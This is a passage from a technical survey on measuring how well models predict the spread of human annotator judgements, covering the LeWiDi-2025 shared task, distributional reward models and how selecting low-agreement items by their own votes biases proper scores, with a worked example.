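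Lyu and colleagues also reimplemented the fine-tuning method of Chen and colleagues. Fine-tuning did better than steering on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Its average distance was 0.338, and its distance on ChaosNLI was 0.184. Steering trains at most 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for fine-tuning, but the difference in time is smaller. On a dataset of helpfulness ratings, steering took about 189 minutes in total and fine-tuning took 210 to 240.

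#### Ranked probability score or cross-entropy

For the 11 ordinal benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues trained a second version with cross-entropy instead of the ranked probability score. Qwen's average Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.370 with the ranked probability score and 0.389 with cross-entropy, and the ranked probability score did better on every benchmark. Across all four judges, it did better in 39 of 42 comparisons.

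The average difference in ranked probability score was only 0.002. Both losses are strictly proper, so they have the same ideal prediction. The larger gap in Jensen-Shannon distance may arise partly because that measure gives better scores to overconfident predictions when there are few votes. The experiment therefore gives a modest reason to prefer the ranked probability score for ordinal ratings, but does not show a large improvement in predicting g.

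#### Limits on its use

Steering requires access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. Its corrections are also fitted to a particular rating task. When Lyu and colleagues applied corrections trained on one benchmark to another, the average ranked probability score was 0.850 (lower is better), compared with 0.473 for corrections trained on the same benchmark. Dirichlet calibration transferred better, with a score of 0.732.

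With only 100 training items, Dirichlet calibration was slightly better than steering on two of three benchmarks and worse on the third. A project with a small labelled set could reasonably start with calibration, which is also much simpler.

### Predicting annotators in LeWiDi-2025

The methods described so far predict an item's distribution directly. The leading teams in LeWiDi-2025 instead predicted how each annotator would vote and then combined the predictions. The competition used four datasets and had one task for predicting distributions and another for predicting individual votes.

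| Dataset | Items | Votes | Annotators | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 31,984 | 872 | 704 |
| Irony (MultiPICo), yes or no | 18,778 | 94,342 | 506 | 3,756 |
| Paraphrases, −5 to 5 | 500 | 2,000 | 4 | 50 |
| Inference (VariErr NLI), one or more of 3 labels | 500 | 1,933 | 4 | 50 |

According to Leonardelli and colleagues, 53 people registered and 15 teams submitted predictions. The overall ranking averages each team's rank on the four datasets. Teams share a rank if a significance test found no difference between them and the leader of their group. Teams that skipped a dataset got the score of random predictions. The table gives distances for the distribution task, where lower is better.

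| System | Average rank | Sarcasm (Wasserstein) | Irony (Manhattan) | Paraphrases (Wasserstein) | Inference (Manhattan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 1.5 | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 2.75 | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 3 | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| McMaster | 4.25 | 0.803 | 0.439 | 1.605 | 0.638 |
| Most frequent answer | 7.25 | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

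PromotionGo entered only the irony task and tied for first place with a score of 0.428. Opt-ICL also won the task of predicting individual votes, although its error rate on irony was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent answer.

#### Opt-ICL

Sorensen and Choi (2025) built the system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The prompt describes the task and gives the annotator's details, such as age and gender, where available. It then lists as many of that person's earlier ratings as fit, on average between 16 and 35 depending on the dataset, and ends with the new item. For each person who judged the item, the system reads the model's probability for each possible rating, then averages these distributions across people.

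The model was first trained on more than 40 datasets that involve variation or uncertainty, then on each dataset from the LeWiDi competition in the same format. All the ratings in a LeWiDi prompt came from one person, to teach the model to infer someone's habits from examples.

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrases | Inference |
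|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.20 | 0.449 |
| One earlier rating per person | 0.851 | 0.448 | 2.27 | 0.484 |
| No personal details | 0.751 | 0.430 | 1.17 | 0.458 |
| No training on the LeWiDi dataset | 0.963 | 0.486 | 1.15 | 0.446 |
| No training on the 40 other datasets | 0.749 | 0.450 | 1.21 | 0.418 |

Earlier ratings helped on every dataset, though the difference on inference was not significant. Personal details made little difference. Training on the dataset itself was important for sarcasm and irony, which have far more votes, but not for the two small datasets.

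For sarcasm and inference, Sorensen and Choi averaged the predicted distribution with the counts of the single answers predicted for each person, because this scored better on the development data. This averaging moves predictions towards certainty. It may have corrected underconfidence, but overconfident predictions can also score better on Wasserstein and Manhattan distance when there are only four or five votes.

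#### DeMeVa

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used GPT-4o without further training. Each prompt contained ten of an annotator's earlier ratings, chosen either to resemble the new item or to preserve the proportions of that person's different ratings. The second method gave better distributions for sarcasm, with a distance of 0.792 against 0.840, but made almost no difference for irony. Including annotators' written explanations reduced the distances for paraphrases and inference.

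The system picked up some of the annotators' personal habits. One paraphrase annotator often gave a 0 where others gave negative ratings, and the system predicted the same pattern for that person. The system also often predicted unanimity on items that had divided people. In one irony example, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators considered the reply ironic, although nothing in the post makes the irony obvious.

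DeMeVa counts only each annotator's most likely answer, which partly explains this false agreement. Opt-ICL avoids this by keeping the probabilities, at least on the datasets where it doesn't mix in single answers.

A much smaller model sometimes did better than large language models. Twinhter, which trained a BERT model on pairs of texts and annotators, had the lowest distances on both small datasets. Its inference score was much better than Opt-ICL's and DeMeVa's, though the test set had only 50 items and the same four people had judged everything.

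The competition also told teams who had judged each test item. A system that averages over those people predicts ĝ for that panel, so it can score better than a perfect prediction of g.

### Reward models that predict a distribution

The reward models used in RLHF raise a similar problem, because they usually give each response a single number. When the training data are comparisons between two responses, the usual model is

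P(B preferred to A) = 1/(1 + exp(r(A) − r(B))).

If 70% of annotators prefer B, the model learns to score B 0.85 higher than A. This gap is the same whether the other 30% slightly prefer A or consider B seriously harmful.

Numerical ratings record how strongly people feel, but a model that predicts only the mean rating hides disagreement between raters. Suppose everyone rates response A 3 out of 5, while 70% of people rate response B 5 and 30% rate it 1. B's mean is 3.8, so a system that maximises the mean chooses B, and the mean doesn't show that 30% of people gave B the lowest rating.

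*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, traces such problems to "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's preferences but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The paper proposes predicting a distribution of utilities for each response, where a utility is a number for how good the response is to someone. A wide distribution can reveal hidden context. Predicting distributions also lets a system avoid risk by maximising a low percentile instead of the mean. In the example, the 20th percentile is 3 for A and 1 for B, so the system would choose A.

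Some reward models describe this distribution by a mean μ and a variance σ². If the utilities of A and B are independent draws from bell curves, the probability that B wins is

Φ((μ_B − μ_A)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. A response with a large variance has win rates that change slowly with the quality of its rivals. If it wins 60% of comparisons with weak responses and still wins 45% with strong ones, the model can infer that opinions of it vary widely.

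A single bell curve can't represent two opposed groups, so other reward models predict several quantiles. For a quantile level q and a prediction t, the penalty for a rating y is q(y − t) if y is above t and (1 − q)(t − y) if y is below t. The expected penalty is lowest when t is the true quantile. For response B, a model trained with q = 0.2 would predict 1, and one trained with q = 0.5 would predict 5.

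Comparisons contain less information about the spread than ratings do. If 70% of people prefer response B to response A, this fits any means and variances for which (μ_B − μ_A)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²) is about 0.52. Comparisons with other responses narrow the possibilities, but Siththaranjan and colleagues leave it an open question when the method recovers the true distribution of utilities.

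## Scoring low-agreement items separately

An average score gives every test item the same weight, and on many test sets people agree about most items. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, measured agreement on the test set of Offenseval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive tweets. They drew 1,173 tweets at random and had five crowd workers judge each one. All five workers agreed on 76% of the tweets, four agreed on 15%, and they split three to two on just under 10%.

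A group this small hardly affects overall accuracy. If a system's accuracy on the three-to-two tweets rose from 60% to 70%, its overall accuracy would rise by only one percentage point. A system that labelled 95% of the other tweets correctly and guessed at random on these would still score 91% overall.

Yet a predicted distribution is most useful for these items. If 95% of a population would choose one label, a model that gives that label 100% is off by five percentage points, a squared error of 0.0025. If only 60% would choose it, the same prediction has a squared error of 0.16, which is 64 times as large. Because most items are easy, an average over all items can hide failure on the contested ones, so there is a case for reporting low-agreement items separately.

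The argument for scoring low-agreement items separately is stronger for accuracy than for proper scores. Suppose that 10% of the items split 60/40 and the rest split 95/5. If a model always gives the majority label a probability of 100%, then 88% of its excess squared error comes from the 60/40 items. The average score includes this error but doesn't show which items it comes from.

### Accuracy at different levels of agreement

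Nie and colleagues sorted the items in ChaosNLI by the entropy of their 100 votes and divided them into groups of about equal size. They then tested nine language models trained on ordinary labels. Accuracy against the majority label fell from about 90% in the groups with the most agreement to about 50% in those with the least. On the most divided items, most models stayed below 60%, and some did no better than always giving the most common label. Nie and colleagues concluded that most of the models' remaining mistakes on these benchmarks were on items that divide people, and questioned whether higher majority-label accuracy on those items was worth pursuing.

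Leonardelli and colleagues found a similar drop. They collected five votes on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. They trained BERT on tweets on which at least four annotators agreed, then tested it separately at each level of agreement. They also rescored 81 of the 85 systems submitted to Offenseval. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the system flags.

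| Annotators who agreed | BERT on the new dataset | Average of 81 Offenseval systems | Offenseval tweets in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 0.860 | 0.915 | 887 |
| Four of five | 0.768 | 0.817 | 173 |
| Three of five | 0.574 | 0.656 | 113 |

Training on contested tweets did not close the gap. A version of the model trained only on three-to-two tweets scored 0.567 on other three-to-two tweets and just 0.662 on unanimous ones. Replacing the three-to-two training labels with random ones lowered the average F1 score across all test tweets from 0.639 to 0.505, so the original labels were still informative.

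Part of the drop comes from the labels themselves. Suppose that a share g of the population favours the majority's answer. If five votes split three to two, the probability that the three are on the population's side is

g³(1 − g)² / [g³(1 − g)² + g²(1 − g)³] = g.

A classifier that always knew the population's majority would therefore match the recorded label of a three-to-two tweet only 60% of the time if the population splits 60/40, and 70% of the time if it splits 70/30. When all five votes agree, it would match the label 88% of the time for a 60/40 population. The systems' F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.66 on three-to-two tweets can't be compared directly with these accuracies, but they may not be far below what a perfect classifier could achieve.

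The same limit is less severe with 100 votes. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people judge 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. The second group's majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. Low accuracy on contested items is therefore partly a reason to score the predicted distribution on those items instead of using majority labels.

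### Scoring decisions against stable opinions

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, score low-agreement items together with the rest. A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, so they score each decision by the share of people who would agree with it. If people split 60/40 on a comment, even the better decision earns only 60% of the credit.

They don't use the raw votes, because people make slips and sometimes contradict themselves. They try to recover each person's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly without remembering earlier answers. Let p be the probability that a vote differs from the voter's primary label. For a yes-or-no question, two votes by the same person disagree when exactly one of them differs, so the rate of self-disagreement is

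r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.

Some datasets contain repeated judgements, often because researchers used them to check attention. Gordon and colleagues group items by how closely people agree and estimate p for each group. They then correct the observed share ĝ of "yes" votes:

corrected share = (ĝ − p)/(1 − 2p).

They set any negative result to zero. They then draw about ten labels per item from the corrected distribution and calculate any ordinary metric against those labels.

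The main example is Jigsaw, a set of 1.8 million online comments with 4 to 10 votes each on whether the comment is toxic. It includes 100,696 repeated judgements. On comments where 55% to 60% of votes agreed, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18. If six of ten people call such a comment toxic, the corrected share is 65%. The correction moves the distribution towards agreement, because random slips make opinions look more evenly divided than they are.

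Gordon and colleagues applied this to an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label and would score 100% in an ordinary evaluation.

| Dataset | Oracle's accuracy against primary labels | Against raw votes |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of climate articles | 62.6% | 49.1% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10H, everyday images | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 99.7% | 98.7% |

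The credibility figure depends on a doubtful estimate of p. The credibility dataset has no repeated judgements, so Gordon and colleagues predicted each vote from patterns in the other votes and used the prediction error as p. They could try both methods on the adult-content data, where repeated judgements gave a p of 0.05 and the prediction error gave 0.23.

The reported metric for Jigsaw is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the comment behind a randomly chosen toxic vote has a higher predicted score than the comment behind a randomly chosen non-toxic vote, with ties counting half. A real classifier's AUC fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against primary labels, and the oracle's was 0.734.

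Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy, but a model that predicts the distribution can achieve a higher area under the curve. Suppose that 40% of people call one comment toxic and 10% call another toxic. The oracle gives both comments the same answer and scores 0.50, while a model that predicts 40% and 10% scores 0.70.

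The correction has some support. In 2,662 cases, an annotator had judged the same comment at least three times, so Gordon and colleagues could treat that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. Starting from one vote per person, the method closed only 27% of the gap between the oracle's uncorrected accuracy and its accuracy against these labels.

The corrected shares also describe something slightly different from g, which includes the slips people would make. Because the method assesses a single decision for each item, it gives no credit for distinguishing a 60/40 split from a 90/10 one. The method suits a system that must choose one action for everyone, but evaluating predicted distributions still requires a proper score.

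### Recent results on contested items

Averages can also hide where an improvement occurs. Pavlovic and colleagues separated digit images on which all annotators agreed from those on which they disagreed. Agreement was unanimous for 60% of handwritten digits, but for only 19% of artificial images that blend two digits. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence of predictions by LeNet, a small image classifier, from the human votes.

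| Training target | Handwritten, agreed | Handwritten, varied | Artificial, agreed | Artificial, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.178 | 2.214 | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| New majority labels | 0.175 | 1.661 | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| Human soft labels | 0.181 | 0.669 | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Replacing majority labels with human soft labels made almost no difference where people agreed, but cut the divergence by roughly half or more where their judgements varied. The original labels for the artificial images were distributions that another model had generated. Training on these gave worse results than training on human majority labels. On images where people's judgements varied, the resulting classifier was 88% accurate against the synthetic labels but only 56% accurate against the human ones.

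Pavlovic and colleagues used the same votes, about six per image, to form the groups and to score the predictions. The target in the agreed group is therefore always a single label, so complete certainty in that label gets the best score, while the target in the varied group always contains disagreement. Reusing the votes exaggerates the contrast between the groups, although the differences between training targets on varied images are large.

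Moral judgements show a similar pattern for language models. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved acceptably. To make models less likely to repeat memorised answers, they had a model rewrite the dilemmas and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. They had 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma, and asked each of ten language models for the same number of answers.

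The share of "acceptable" answers from the GPT models differed from the human share by an average of 0.25, compared with 0.22 for a panel that combined several models. The models matched people well when at least 90% of the commenters agreed. When commenters were split almost evenly, the difference rose to 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.30 for the panel, because even the best models often gave nearly the same answer every time, usually "acceptable".

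On an evenly split dilemma, chance alone produces an average difference of about 0.10 between the proportions in 32 human judgements and 32 model answers, even if the model's probabilities are correct. Predicting 50% for every dilemma with a split between 50/50 and 60/40 would never be off by more than 0.10. The models did far worse than this on the contested dilemmas, so noise can't explain the result. However, always predicting 50% would do badly on the dilemmas people agree about.

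*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where models rank differently on ordinary and contested items. It compares DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, which reason at length before answering, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics, which could make the models less sensitive to disagreement. Both kinds of model had to predict how annotators had divided on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

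On 1,000 randomly chosen items per dataset, the reasoning models were closer to the human shares than the ordinary models in 62% of comparisons. On 200 contested items per dataset, they were closer in only 18%. Making them reason for longer did not significantly improve their predictions on the contested items. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step helped in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on contested ones. The reasoning models date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for later ones.

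### Items in the wrong group

Ni and colleagues classed an item as contested if it had at least two dissenting votes and a minority share between a third and a half. With five votes, this means a three-to-two split. If 80% of a population would call a remark offensive, five votes split three to two 26% of the time. When they do, the correct prediction of 80% differs from the observed share by 0.24 on average, while a prediction of 50% differs by only 0.10. The contested subset therefore favours predictions near 50%, even on items where a large majority of the population agrees. This could explain some of the reasoning models' poor result, but the published win rates don't show how much.

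Errors also occur in the other direction. All five votes on the same remark are "offensive" 33% of the time, which puts it in the unanimous group although a fifth of the population disagrees. With few votes, observed agreement is an unreliable measure of how contested an item is in the population.

The larger problem is that selecting items by their votes makes a proper score improper. Suppose that g = 0.9 for every remark and researchers keep only those on which five votes were not unanimous. All five people say "offensive" with probability 0.59, and removing those cases leaves an average observed share of

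(0.9 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59) = 0.76.

In the low-agreement group, the correct prediction of 90% looks overconfident, and a model that predicts 76% scores better. In the unanimous group, the observed share is almost always 100%, so the same correct prediction looks too cautious.

The general result follows from the way proper scores average. Let w be a weight that depends on an item's votes, such as 1 for a split vote and 0 for a unanimous one. The expected weighted score is

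E[w S(f, ĝ)] = Σ E[w ĝ(c)] S(f, c),

which is lowest when f(c) = E[w ĝ(c)]/E[w]. This is the average observed share among the items that researchers keep, and it usually differs from g.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasters face the same problem when the public assesses them only after disasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that always predicting a disaster becomes a good strategy if nobody checks the forecasts for quiet days. A forecaster must then choose between an honest forecast and one that will look good after a disaster.

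Scoring forecasts only on the highest outcomes can favour a worse forecaster, as a simulation of 10,000 outcomes showed. Each outcome came from a bell curve whose centre changed from case to case. One forecaster predicted the correct curve, while an "extremist" always predicted that curve shifted upwards by 2.5. Over all outcomes, the continuous ranked probability score (lower is better) was 0.46 for the correct forecasts and 2.05 for the extremist's. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the correct forecasts scored 0.96 and the extremist's scored 0.79.

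A split vote corresponds to the extreme event, so testing models only on items with split votes rewards models that predict disagreement everywhere. Lerch and colleagues found that the reversal disappeared when the available information predicted the outcomes well. Similarly, the problem is serious with five votes per item but small with 100, because with 100 votes the observed share has a standard deviation of at most five percentage points. The sharp fall in accuracy that Nie and colleagues found is therefore not mainly a product of how they grouped the items.

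*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives an everyday example. A supermarket forecasts how many units of each product it will sell tomorrow. For products that sell nothing, every forecast above zero turns out to be too high, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Likewise, every prediction below 100% looks too low on an item with a unanimous vote.

Tichy recommends grouping cases by their forecasts instead, as in an ordinary calibration check. Lerch and colleagues also consider this safe, since calibrated forecasts stay calibrated when cases are grouped by forecast value.

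### Fairer ways to group items

For human ratings, the most direct remedy is to group items by the votes of one set of annotators and score the predictions against the votes of another. If both sets come from the same population and vote independently, each new vote has distribution g regardless of how the first set voted, so the correct prediction has the best expected score in every group. Nie and colleagues did nearly this, using the original five votes to choose inference pairs and 100 new votes to evaluate models. Nearly everyone agrees on some of their contested pairs, such as the headphones pair, but the choice of pairs does not bias the scores against a correct prediction for the new annotators.

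With only five votes per item, researchers can set aside each vote in turn, use the other four to assign the item to a group, and score the prediction on the vote they set aside. They then average the scores in each group. The same item can fall into different groups depending on which vote is set aside. The groups remain imprecise, since four votes on an item that splits people 80/20 are unanimous 41% of the time, but this way of grouping doesn't favour any prediction.

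Researchers can also group items by something they know before collecting votes, such as the topic, the source or the output of an earlier model. Leonardelli and colleagues trained five BERT classifiers on an older dataset of abusive tweets and checked how often they agreed. Agreement among the classifiers had a correlation of 0.51 with agreement among the human annotators, but it separated the tweets only roughly. By the paper's counts, annotators split three to two on 34% of the tweets that had split the classifiers three to two, and on 21% of the tweets on which all five classifiers had agreed.

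Such a screen can also save money. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to clear ones. This does not bias the scores if the number of annotators is chosen before any votes are collected, but adding annotators only after a split vote brings back the selection problem.

Plank lists several other ways researchers have divided the data, including by clusters of annotators and by whether annotators flagged an item as uncertain. An annotator's flag is not independent of their own vote, so flags should also come from people whose votes are not part of the score.

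Comparisons between models should use the same groups of items. Grouping items by each model's own predictions tests whether that model predicts disagreement reliably, but the groups then contain different items for each model. The predictions of one fixed model can instead define the groups for all of them.

For yes-or-no judgements, researchers can avoid grouping items by using a proper score that puts most of its weight on decision thresholds near 50%, so that errors on contested items count most. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted proper scores for extreme events. In their simulation, a version that emphasised high outcomes restored the correct ranking, with a score of 0.018 for the correct forecasts and 0.575 for the extremist's. They also found that such scores were often no better than ordinary ones at detecting differences between forecasts. Researchers should therefore choose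 the weights to suit how the predictions will be used, rather than in the hope of needing less data.

### A worked example

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 remarks. On 800 of them, 90% of the population would say "offensive", and on the other 200, 60% would. Researchers don't know which remarks are which. They could report results by level of agreement as follows:

1. Ask five people to judge each remark, and separate the remarks with unanimous votes from those with split votes.
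2. Ask five other people from the same population to judge every remark.
3. Score each model against the second panel's votes, using a proper score.
4. Remove the noise floor to estimate each model's distance from g.
5. Report the size of each group, and include a baseline that gives every remark the same prediction.

The first panel is unanimous on 59% of the clear remarks and 9% of the contested ones. The unanimous group therefore has about 490 remarks, and the split group has 510. About 328 of the split group, or nearly two-thirds, are clear remarks that happened to receive a split vote.

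The evaluation compares a correct model that predicts 90% and 60%, a cautious model that predicts 75% and 55%, and a baseline that predicts the overall share, 84%, for every remark. The first rows of the table show the scores researchers would get if they skipped the second panel and used the votes that formed the groups. Each score is the expected squared error, (f − y)², and lower is better.

| Votes used for scoring | Group | Remarks | Correct | Cautious | Baseline |
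|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | Split | 510 | 0.220 | 0.206 | 0.236 |
| First panel | Unanimous | 490 | 0.016 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Second panel | Split | 510 | 0.144 | 0.159 | 0.167 |
| Second panel | Unanimous | 490 | 0.095 | 0.117 | 0.101 |
| Second panel, noise removed | Split | 510 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Second panel, noise removed | Unanimous | 490 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| Either panel | All | 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.139 | 0.134 |

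To calculate the first score, let f be the predicted share and m the average observed share in part of a group. The expected squared error is then m(1 − m) + (f − m)². Among the clear remarks with split votes, m is 0.756, so the correct prediction of 0.9 scores 0.205. Among the contested ones, m is 0.573, so the correct prediction of 0.6 scores 0.245. The average, weighted by the 328 clear and 182 contested remarks, is 0.220.

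The cautious model beats the correct one on the split group when judged by the first panel's votes. With the second panel's votes, m returns to 0.9 and 0.6, and the correct model wins in both groups. The two methods give the same overall averages because the distortions in the two groups cancel.

The noise correction must also use the second panel. If researchers apply it to the votes that formed the groups, it no longer works within each group. The correct prediction would average −0.014 on clear remarks with split votes and +0.010 on those with unanimous votes, and only its average over all remarks would be zero.

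The baseline beats the cautious model overall, by 0.134 to 0.139, but the separate scores show that the cautious model is closer to g on the split group. It loses overall because it greatly overstates disagreement on the unanimous group.

Comparing models with a constant baseline also helps avoid giving them credit for uncertainty alone. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, a uniform prediction over the three labels had a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.36, better than the 0.67 of the best of Nie and colleagues' nine models. Reporting only the contested group would make uniform predictions look better than they are, as it would for Kohli's heavily smoothed model.

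Group sizes matter because the contested group is usually the smallest. In the Offenseval sample it had 113 tweets, so an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 75%. Averaging over 81 systems doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all classified the same tweets. Researchers who want to compare models on contested items may need to collect more of them, selected by a method that doesn't depend on the votes used for scoring.
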